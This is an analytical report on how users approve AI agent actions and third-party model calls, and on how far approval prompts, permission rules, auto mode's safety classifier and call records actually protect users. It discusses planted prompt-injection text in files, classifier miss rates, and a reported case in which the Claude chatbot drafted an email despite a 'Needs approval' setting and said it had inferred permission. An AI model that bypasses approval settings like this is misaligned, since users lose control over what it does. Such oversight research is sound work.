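|---|---|
| You asked: "Summarise the 12 files in my project folder." | The conversation |
| The note-taking server wrote this prompt: "Summarise this file in five sentences." | The server's connection, and the text common to all 12 requests |
| The server has attached 7,200 words, which it labels as your 12 files. Open any file to read or remove its text. | The 12 requests |
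| Your model provider will receive all of this text. The server will receive the summaries. | The host's model settings |
| These 12 calls will cost up to 8 cents. The server may ask for more. The host will stop and ask you again before the total passes 35 cents. | The token limits, the price list and the user's budget |
| This is the server's first set of requests for this task. | The host's list of earlier approvals |

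The screen would name the actual model and provider. Its 35-cent figure has to be a limit that the host enforces, because the host can't calculate in advance how much text the server will add. The screen includes the words "which it labels as" because a host that hasn't read the folder can't verify its contents. Hossain and colleagues advise showing where evidence is missing.

The host should treat removing a file as an edit, so that it doesn't hold up the other 11 files. The host could replace the doctor's letter with "The user removed this text" and still run the call. This wastes a fraction of a cent, but the host then has a response for every request when it retries the tool call.

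Later approval screens can be shorter. When the server asks for a second call on the third file, the host could show the 400 new words, the running total, and a line such as "The server adds a glossary entry for QBR to the prompt you approved earlier." For the merge, it could list the source file for each of the 12 summaries. In the example of the summary for colleagues, the host would repeat the rule against medical details above that list, and the user could open the sentence about a dosage to see that it came from the doctor's letter.

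This design is untested, and it would do little for a user who presses "Allow" without reading. Even a careful reader couldn't tell from the screen how the model will respond to a planted sentence, or whether the attached text matches the files unless the host can read them too.

The ledger in Hossain and colleagues' study relied on a trusted monitor that recorded what happened to every file. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had complete records, and 51 when it had partial ones. An MCP host normally has only partial records, because they cover what the server sends and receives through the host but not what the server does by itself. The user can remove the doctor's letter from the prompt, but the note-taking server still has it and may already have sent it to another model.

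## What users inspect when asked to approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost everything it asks to do. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97% that August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Both figures are for agent actions, such as running a command or changing a file, not model calls. Anthropic sees them as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they face many approval prompts. It concedes that most of the requests are probably safe and routine, but thinks a rate this high means many users click without reading.

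The approval rate can't establish that, though it may well be true. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer still approves 99%. Suppose a user gets 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad, and approves 97%. The 30 refusals could include all 10 bad requests or none of them. A 97% approval rate guarantees that the user approved some bad requests only if more than 3% of requests deserve refusal. If 50 of the 1,000 were bad, for example, a user who refused 30 must have approved at least 20 bad ones. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests deserved refusal.

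The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals fell from 70 to 30 per 1,000 requests, perhaps because users paid less attention or because newer models proposed fewer bad commands. The people who still see approval prompts may also be a different group, since anyone tired of the prompts can switch them off.

### A test with a planted command

A better test is to show people a request that any careful reader would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which wouldn't run even if approved. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks requests in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

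Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, the reviewer and testers both blocked 137 commands (937 − 800) and both allowed 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
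| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 5%. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the reviewer alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's score stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. But each tester met only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

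The margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points with this many testers, so chance is a minor concern. The setting is a bigger concern because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which gave them less reason to read the commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused, so some of the 143 may have refused out of general caution. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, which it published in the announcement that made automated review the default, with no sign of peer review.

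People working on their own projects might do much better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better before manual approval looked like a reliable safeguard.

Anthropic also has some evidence from people's work on their own projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

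None of this describes a person who reads everything. In March, Anthropic wrote that its automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

### What people say they read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could choose more than one answer:

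| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| I look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The gap between the 47.7% who say they read carefully and the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command may mean that people read less carefully than they say. But the two figures come from different people in different situations, and someone can read a command carefully without seeing what's wrong with it. People probably do overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher than a third.

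Carefulness in reviewing code doesn't seem to carry over to approving actions, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often do so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write and 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance.

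Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Wu and colleagues don't treat every such approval as a mistake, since a quick glance may be enough for a familiar, low-risk action. But 21% of developers often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, which is hard to call low-risk.

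People put more effort into checking finished work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% manually review the changes an agent has made, and 67.0% look at its logs or its reasoning trace, the running account an agent displays of what it is doing and why. However, 42.1% sometimes stop reading the trace early or skip it because of time, fatigue or sheer volume. One interviewee said the reasoning disappeared once the final answer appeared, and another found the history of operations hard to validate.

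Some activity is never shown to users in a useful form. Coding agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, which work in parallel on the main agent's instructions. One interviewee said of the subagents' activity and instructions that "you can't really perceive that". This complaint is the closest in the interviews to the subject of third-party model calls, because a subagent runs a model on a prompt the user didn't write, but the prompt comes from the user's own agent rather than a third-party server.

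### Why people approve without checking

People approve bad requests for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Showing fewer prompts, for instance, would help people who have stopped noticing them, but not those who don't understand them.

Habituation is the loss of attention that comes from repetition. It can affect a person who has plenty of time and understands every word. One of the practitioners in the interviews said of seeing similar requests again and again, "After that, I stopped caring." The effect predates AI agents. In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions before every installation. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, reports that four of 24 people (17%) looked at the list when observed installing an app on their own phones. Ten others knew the list existed but ignored it, and three of those ten said they used to look. Around 90% of apps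 triggered the warning, so it did little to distinguish a worrying app from an ordinary one. The sample was small, but in the researchers' separate survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

Some of this decline is sensible, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. But people stop looking closely enough to notice when it isn't, as with the planted commands. A warning's appearance also matters. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell as evidence that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that people habituate less to warnings whose appearance changes.

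Even users who read permissions often misunderstand them. Felt and colleagues asked 302 people three questions each about what Android permissions allow, and only eight (3%) got all three right. Those who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation still averaged only 30.3% correct answers, against 18.6% for the rest. Part of the confusion came from the wording. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". When asked what it allowed, 35.3% correctly chose placing calls, and 31.8% wrongly thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card.

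Better information can fix part of this. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the full log approved far fewer unsafe requests than those who saw a short description. Both groups only had to review requests, so most of the difference presumably came from the information they were shown. Reading the log took more effort, with an average score of 44.3 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the short description.

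Users under time pressure may not read a prompt, even one they would have understood. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver something and deciding "I'm not going to read anything". Another pointed out that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A better-designed dialog may not change this behavior, because these users are choosing how to spend limited time.

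Interruption matters even without a deadline. An approval prompt usually arrives while the user is thinking about something else, and to judge it they have to stop and work out what the agent is doing. The Android list had a similar problem. It appeared after the user had picked an app and pressed "Download", when all that remained was to finish installing it, and ten of the 24 people in the laboratory had never noticed it.

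Evidence on interruption in agent use is limited. Developers are somewhat more likely to admit approving code they don't fully understand if they find it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks (a correlation of 0.24) or if they find approval requests and other interruptions demanding (0.22). These correlations are weak and concern approving code rather than actions, and Wu and colleagues can't tell the direction of influence.

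### Requests that people refuse

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests.

Anthropic takes this as evidence that users scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but a rejection rate, like an approval rate, also depends on how many plans deserved rejection. Rejecting a plan can also be a normal part of working, since the user often wants a better one, whereas rejecting a command may only delay the job.

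What users look for could explain some of the gap. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People seem to check mainly whether the agent is doing what they wanted, which is easy to judge from a plan but not from a line of shell code.

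Salerno and colleagues report that 76.6% of their respondents say they check requests more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% say they do when a request is unexpected. These are again self-reports, but the results of an experiment are consistent with them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. They had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven went beyond them. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, so they were clearly reading something. The seven unrequested actions varied a lot:

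| Unrequested action | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) |

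The phone call probably seemed helpful and harmless. Nobody had asked for it, but many participants may have wanted it, in which case approving it wasn't a lapse of attention. The public post, at the other end of the range, is the action that would most obviously embarrass or endanger someone. The rates for the actions in between are too similar to support a fine-grained relationship between risk and care.

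Yan's participants refused about 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers refused under 14% of the dangerous commands. But the conditions were much easier in Yan's experiment. There were only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and participants had nothing to do but supervise the assistant. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, which gave participants a reason to keep checking. No real money or messages were at stake, so it isn't clear that they would do as well with their own accounts on a busy day.

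### Carrying the results over to model calls

No published study appears to have measured how people respond to an approval prompt for a model call. In the nearest evidence, Wu and colleagues found that 36% of developers often approve access to the internet, external APIs (connections to other companies' software) or connected tools without close review, the highest share among the seven types of action. However, they asked about an agent's access to connected tools, whereas a sampling request is a connected tool's request to use the model.

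Habituation, time pressure and interruption should carry over, since they depend mostly on when and how often a prompt appears. In the earlier example with two rounds of tool use for each of the 12 files, the user faces 72 reviews, six per file. If the doctor's letter is the tenth file, its first review comes after 54 others. At that point in a session, Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands. Some decline seems very likely here too, but the 5% rate shouldn't be applied to the letter, because it is a different kind of problem and its owner might notice it.

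The length of the prompts probably makes the problem worse. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. That might be long enough to check a one-line command or a plain description of an action, but not to find a letter in a 600-word prompt.

Comprehension is harder to predict. Sampling prompts are mostly in ordinary language, so users may understand them better than they understood Android permissions. But "Allow the note-taking server to use your model?" sounds like a question about software settings, and a user could easily agree without realising that this would send a medical letter to another company. Android users similarly misread a permission to make calls as permission to charge their credit card.

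Model calls also lack the signs of danger that make people hesitate. A sampling request doesn't delete or overwrite anything on the user's computer, so it looks like read-only access. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents are more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% say they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A user could react either way to the same request, depending on whether they notice what the prompt contains. Someone who would approve "Summarise file 10" might refuse if the host displayed "This prompt includes a medical letter".

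Users may also focus on the wrong one of the two reviews in a sampling exchange. Developers check what an agent has produced more carefully than what it asks to do. A user with the same habit would read the finished summary closely and skim the prompt that led to it. They would catch a bad summary, but only after the model provider had received the letter.

Most of the evidence comes from developers using coding agents, and a person summarising a folder of notes may behave differently. That person might be less practised at judging what software does, but would know their own files far better than the paid testers knew the code in front of them. Yan's participants are probably more like this person than the developers are, though they too were looking at unfamiliar material, an invented day in someone else's life.

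Researchers could easily test this directly. They could ask people to have 12 of their own documents summarised, include one that each person had said they wanted to keep private, and count how many people remove it or refuse the request. Randomising that document's position would let them measure habituation without the doubt that affects the 17% and 5% figures. They would also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise the test would count a user who refuses everything, and so gets no summaries, as a success.

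## Deciding in advance or letting another model decide

If people stop reading approval prompts as the number of prompts grows, the obvious remedy is to show them fewer. The user can either set a standing permission, a rule set once (allow, ask or never) that applies to later requests, or leave the decisions to an automated reviewer. Almost all the evidence on both approaches concerns agent actions, and only part of it applies to model calls.

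### What a permission should cover

"Always allow the note-taking server to use my model" is a poor standing permission because it names the component without specifying what text the server may send, for what purpose, at what cost or for how long. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and should keep limits in place when the agent changes its plan. By that standard, a user who lets the server summarise a folder hasn't agreed to let it tag their notes.

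A better permission for the 12 files might look like this:

| Part | Terms | How the host applies them |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The note-taking server, in the version installed today | Each server has its own connection, and an update ends the permission |
| Data | 11 of the files, plus up to 400 words of looked-up text per round; never the doctor's letter | The host compares each prompt with the files |
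| Purpose | "Summarise this file in five sentences", then one request to merge the summaries | The host checks that the instruction is unchanged |
| Budget | At most 34 calls and 35 cents, on the model already in use | The host checks the total before each call |
| Duration | Until the merged summary is ready, or one hour | The host deletes the permission |
| Anything else | Ask, or refuse if nobody is there to answer | The host treats it as a new request |

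With two rounds of tool use, 11 files need 33 calls, and the merge needs one more. A single decision would replace 68 reviews, two for each call.

To enforce the spending cap, the host works out the most that the next call could cost and runs it only if:

spent so far + (input tokens × input price) + (token limit × output price) ≤ cap

At the illustrative prices used earlier, the 11 files cost up to 28 cents and the merge a cent or two, which is slightly under the cap. A call with a 1,400-word prompt and a 300-token output limit costs up to about one cent. If the task has already spent 33 cents, the host can run one such call but may have to stop before the next. The host also has to count each unfinished call at its maximum cost, because a server that sends 12 requests at once could otherwise pass the cap before the host has counted any of them.

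The limits on data and purpose are harder to enforce. A host that can read the folder can check each prompt against the 11 files, and the merge prompt against the summaries it returned earlier. But the server supplies the glossary entries, and the host can limit their length but can't tell where the server got them. A host that can't read the folder has to trust the server's labels, so "never the doctor's letter" only works if those labels are accurate. Even a perfectly enforced permission would let through a sentence that a stranger planted in one of the 11 files, because the user has allowed that file.

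### Defaults and revocation

Any set of rules needs a default for requests that no rule covers. Asking lets the user decide but brings the prompts back. Refusing blocks these requests but can break a task. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Claude Code setting for scripts that refuses everything the user hasn't approved in advance. Refusal is probably the better default for model calls that run while the user is away. If a call is wrongly refused, the user can request the missing summary again in the morning, but they can't get back a letter that has already been sent to a model provider.

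For the same reason, revocation can stop the next call but can't recover text already sent or money already spent. Sampling is easy to revoke under the July 2026 revision of MCP, because the host declares support for it with every request and can stop doing so.

But removing a permission doesn't always end the access. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system for agents in which two calendar permissions can overlap. If the user deletes one, the other may still cover the same dates, and the user has to keep track of the overlaps. Someone who deletes the careful permission above could likewise find that an older "always allow" for the same server still applies. A host could prevent this surprise by showing, after each deletion, what the server can still do.

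Some products have offered no real way to revoke a permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. A new session started without the access, but an old session kept it and could use it again if reopened. As far as they could tell, users could permanently withdraw access only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

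Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Just one proposal addresses keeping private data from the agent's own provider. They also list wasted tokens and money among the threats that deserve more attention. The last two gaps matter a lot for model calls, since the provider receives every prompt and the user often pays for the call.

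### Rules that allow almost anything

Many people write very broad standing permissions when they can. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some kind of shell command without a prompt. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes or uploads a folder, so a rule that allows Python commands allows nearly any action.

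Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The more natural reading is all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a nearly unlimited one. If the figures cover only users who wrote rules, just under half wrote a nearly unlimited one. The share of users with such allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

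Other users do without rules. About 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users decided in advance, but their decision gave the software almost no information about which commands they would object to.

Per-server approval of sampling is much like permission to run Python, because both allow almost any task. A server with unrestricted access to the user's model can use it to summarise a file, analyse someone's medical history or generate spam. People usually choose such a broad rule because it stops the approval prompts in a few seconds, not because they want to allow all of these uses. A narrow rule takes longer to write, and the prompts return whenever the task goes outside it.

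### An experiment with user-written rules

Yan's experiment had 113 participants in three groups, one of which was the 34 people who approved every action. All the participants supervised the same day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

In the automated-review group, a model had judged each action before the study. It allowed eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up travel times, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

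| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring the user to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time in so short a session. They might save time over months of use, because users write them only once.

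The rules were weak mainly because most of them postponed the decision:

| Rule | Times chosen | What happened to the overreach it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 114 of 140 | Participants approved 133 actions and refused 66 |
| Allow | 10 of 140 | 15 actions ran automatically |
| Never | 16 of 140 | The software blocked 31 actions |

Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, a person approved 133 at the time. The rules that decided actions automatically were a net benefit, since they blocked twice as many cases of overreach as they let through. If the rules group had approved overreach at the 40.3% rate of the people who saw every action, about 80 of the 199 prompted actions would have gone ahead, plus the 15 automatic ones. The group would then have blocked 61% of overreach, slightly more than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw every action. The whole gap between the groups therefore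 comes from how people responded to the prompts.

Broad categories partly explain why so many participants chose "ask". "Spend money" covered both the $35 airport ride that the user needed and a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested, so "allow" would have been too loose and "never" too strict. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, even though every private-data action in the study was overreach. They couldn't have known that "never" wouldn't block anything they needed. Even people with consistent views hesitated to commit. Before writing any rules, participants answered "do it automatically" to both examples in a category, or "never" to both, in 22 cases, and only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule.

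The reason people who had written rules then approved so much is less clear. Some may have assumed that whatever still reached them had passed a check. Strict participants who chose "never" also stopped being prompted, which left more permissive ones to answer. This can't explain the overall result, because the blocked share counts the strict participants too. Participants also changed their minds, approving 24 of the 56 prompted actions they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

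The experiment can't separate these explanations because the three designs differ in several ways, including who writes the rules, when people decide and which actions they see. A version with narrower categories might do much better. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gaps were at least as large among the original participants.

Yan's automated reviewer could allow an action or pass it to the user, but it couldn't block anything, so every refusal in the automated-review group came from a person. The 14.5-point difference therefore isn't evidence about a reviewer that makes the final decision.

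Plain-language rules also need something to decide which rule applies. Yan tested a model that sorts MCP tools into categories by name, description and technical format, all of which the server supplies. In a simulation of a "never" rule, the model let through 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sampling requests would be harder to sort because the host would have to find the private information in the prompt itself. A request to summarise a doctor's letter looks the same as a request to summarise meeting notes until somebody reads the attached text.

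### Turning one decision into a rule

People might write better rules if they started from real cases. For example, a host could offer to remember a decision after the user approves something. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing such designs and tests six permission assistants in three scenarios. One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, and according to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

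Inferring a rule from one approval is hard because the approval is compatible with many different rules. Suppose the user approves a summary of some meeting notes. They may be happy to have anything in the folder summarised, or only meeting notes, or only this file. If the assistant picks the whole folder, a doctor's letter in the same folder can go to the model provider without another prompt, even though the user only approved sending the meeting notes.

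Brigham and colleagues found no design that worked best in every case. User input could strengthen privacy and security considerably, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding. But the study used simulated users, so its results depend on assumptions about how people behave that still need to be tested with real users.

A host can also predict what the user would decide instead of applying a rule. Wu, Yang and colleagues built an assistant that does this from a user's earlier choices (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2025). A prediction may fit individual cases better than a crude rule, but the user has no rule to inspect or correct. Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update the user's permissions based on past decisions, with no way to prevent or reverse the change.

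Yan suggests waiting for a pattern, such as repeated approvals of messages to one person, and then offering a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For the 12 files, the host might ask after the third meeting note whether to allow the rest of the meeting notes for this task. Current products sometimes offer a much broader change. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's approval prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who picks it approves the command and lets an automated reviewer make most later decisions in that session.

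### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented automated reviewer in wide use. It relies on a classifier, a separate model that judges whether an action is safe and within the user's request. An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own "deny" and "ask" rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule produces an ordinary approval prompt.
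2. Actions that Anthropic considers low-risk go ahead without review. These include reading and searching files, editing files inside the project folder, and anything that a narrow "allow" rule covers.
3. The classifier gives every other action a quick yes-or-no check and errs on the side of blocking.
4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
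5. After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If it is running without a screen, it stops.

By default, the classifier blocks, for example, sending sensitive data to outside services, mass deletion, changes to live systems, disabling logs, and running code downloaded from strangers. Users and organisations can edit this list and name the services they trust. Later versions also block messages that include sensitive details unless the user has authorised sharing them with that recipient, which comes close to checking what the user agreed to.

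The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans tool results and warns Claude about suspicious text before Claude uses them.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 simulated data leaks:

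| | Ordinary actions blocked | Excessive actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more excessive actions through. The sample included only 52 excessive actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

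In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated the instruction "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated earlier approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Turning one decision into a rule carries the same risk of allowing actions the user never authorised.

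### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans on 14 August, according to Hall's *PSA* (2026). People who had already chosen another default kept it, although they might see a one-time prompt in Claude Code asking whether to switch.

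On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extends automated review well beyond programmers. In Claude Code, the default now also applies beyond those plans. According to newer Anthropic documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 unless a setting overrides it.

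Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's staff as saying that "almost every single person uses auto mode" at the company. This shows that the developers trust their product, but they also know its weak points better than most users do.

The reviewer also makes model calls that the user doesn't see. Each check by the classifier runs a model on a prompt that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic charged those tokens to the user's plan until 7 August, when it stopped doing so for individual and Team customers. The amounts were small, but a tool meant to protect users from actions they hadn't approved was running a model at their expense without asking each time.

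### Safety without control

Anthropic's case for the default is that the reviewer catches more dangerous commands than tired users do, as it did in the study with 1,053 paid testers. Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents often take decisions away from users while giving them the appearance of control. Their walkthroughs from May and June 2026 found quite different arrangements:

| Product | What the user could decide |
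|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval" for each kind of action, but some actions under "Needs approval" ran without a prompt |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, with no way to withdraw it in the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Each covered action, one at a time, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing about the remote browser it used |
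| Codex | Prompts or an automated reviewer, for the whole session |

In the most striking case, the researchers set the creation of email drafts in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and asked for an email. Claude created the draft without asking, and the request in the browser's log carried a label meaning no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the researchers observed the log entry and the missing approval request directly. They could rule out such automatic approvals only by blocking the tool.

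An email draft is nearly harmless because it stays in the user's account until someone sends it, and the researchers had asked for an email. A reviewer judged only on safety would pass this test, and Michael and Roesner don't claim that anyone was harmed. But the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to produce a prompt, and none appeared. Asking for an email shouldn't count as approving the draft, because then "Needs approval" would have no effect on anything the model could trace back to the user's request, which covers most of what an agent does. This was a clear failure of control, though the finding concerns only one kind of action in one product.

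By contrast, Yan's participants in the rules group had control without much protection, because they personally approved most of the overreach that went ahead. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much control or protection they have.

Michael and Roesner's criticism therefore also applies to manual approval. A person who clicks "Allow" 70 times without reading only appears to have control, and the researchers warn that frequent prompts lead people to ignore warnings and grant too much. Restoring the missing prompt would make the "Needs approval" setting work as labeled, but people could still approve requests without reading them.

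Anthropic's argument has a different limit. Even if the reviewer blocked every harmful action, the note-taking server could still tag the user's files without permission. Auto mode even overrides some decisions that users have made, though this is surely safer. It ignores very broad "allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let commands bypass the classifier. The rules stay in the settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

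People can knowingly hand routine decisions to an automated reviewer and still be in charge. In Claude Code, users can turn auto mode off, and their "deny" and "ask" rules take priority over the classifier. Michael and Roesner distinguish auto mode from the chatbot's undisclosed review for this reason. The argument that users stay in charge is weaker for people who never chose auto mode. Claude Code shows them a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, but people often skip notices.

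### Reviewing a model call

Auto mode wouldn't protect the doctor's letter in most of the earlier examples. Claude Code lets the agent read files in the project without review because reading changes nothing on the computer. But once the agent has read the letter, its text goes to the model provider in the next prompt. If the note-taking server returns the letter, the classifier may review the tool call, but it never receives the result.

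The closest thing Claude Code has to a review of model calls is in auto mode, where the classifier checks an agent's instructions to a subagent before the subagent starts. Anthropic added this check because the subagent treats its instructions as the user's message, so everything in them looks authorised. An MCP server can create the same confusion by giving its text the role "user". The user has less say in manual mode, where, according to Anthropic, starting a subagent needs no approval.

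Extending this kind of review to sampling requests would be difficult. The classifier resists planted instructions partly because Anthropic removes outside text from its input. That works well enough for tool calls because the classifier can still judge the proposed action, but in a sampling request the outside text is most of what a reviewer has to judge. The reviewer would have to read the prompt to find the doctor's letter, which would expose it to anything a stranger has planted in the files.

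A host can avoid some of these problems by dividing the work between ordinary code and the reviewer. The code can enforce the limits on component, budget and duration, which no text in the prompt can change. It can also compare the prompt with the files the user allowed. The reviewer then checks what remains for private or suspicious passages. It can hold a request back, but it can't approve one that breaks the user's rules. If a planted sentence fools the reviewer, the server still can't send the excluded letter or spend more than 35 cents. The user would see a prompt only when the server requests something outside the permission or the reviewer finds a passage the user might not want to send.

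## Records of model calls that users can read

A host that relies on standing permissions or an automated reviewer runs most model calls without showing the user anything. The user can then find out about a call only from a call record. This is a stored entry that shows who caused the call, what the model received, what it returned and where the response went.

### One entry

Suppose the user once clicked "Always allow" for the note-taking server and has forgotten about it. They ask for the folder summary, the server uses two rounds of tools per file, and the tenth file is the doctor's letter. At the illustrative prices used earlier, the host's entry for the first call on that file could look like this:

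| Part of the entry | Call 28 of 36 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Note-taking server, version 2.3 | Why did the call happen? |
| User action | At 9:02 you asked: "Summarise the 12 files in my project folder." | Why did the call happen? |
| Permission | "Always allow the note-taking server to use my model", which you set on 3 March | Why did the call happen? |
| Prompt | "Summarise this file in five sentences." (written by the server) | What text went to the model? |
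| Attached context | 600 words, which the server labels as file 10; nothing from other servers | What text went to the model? |
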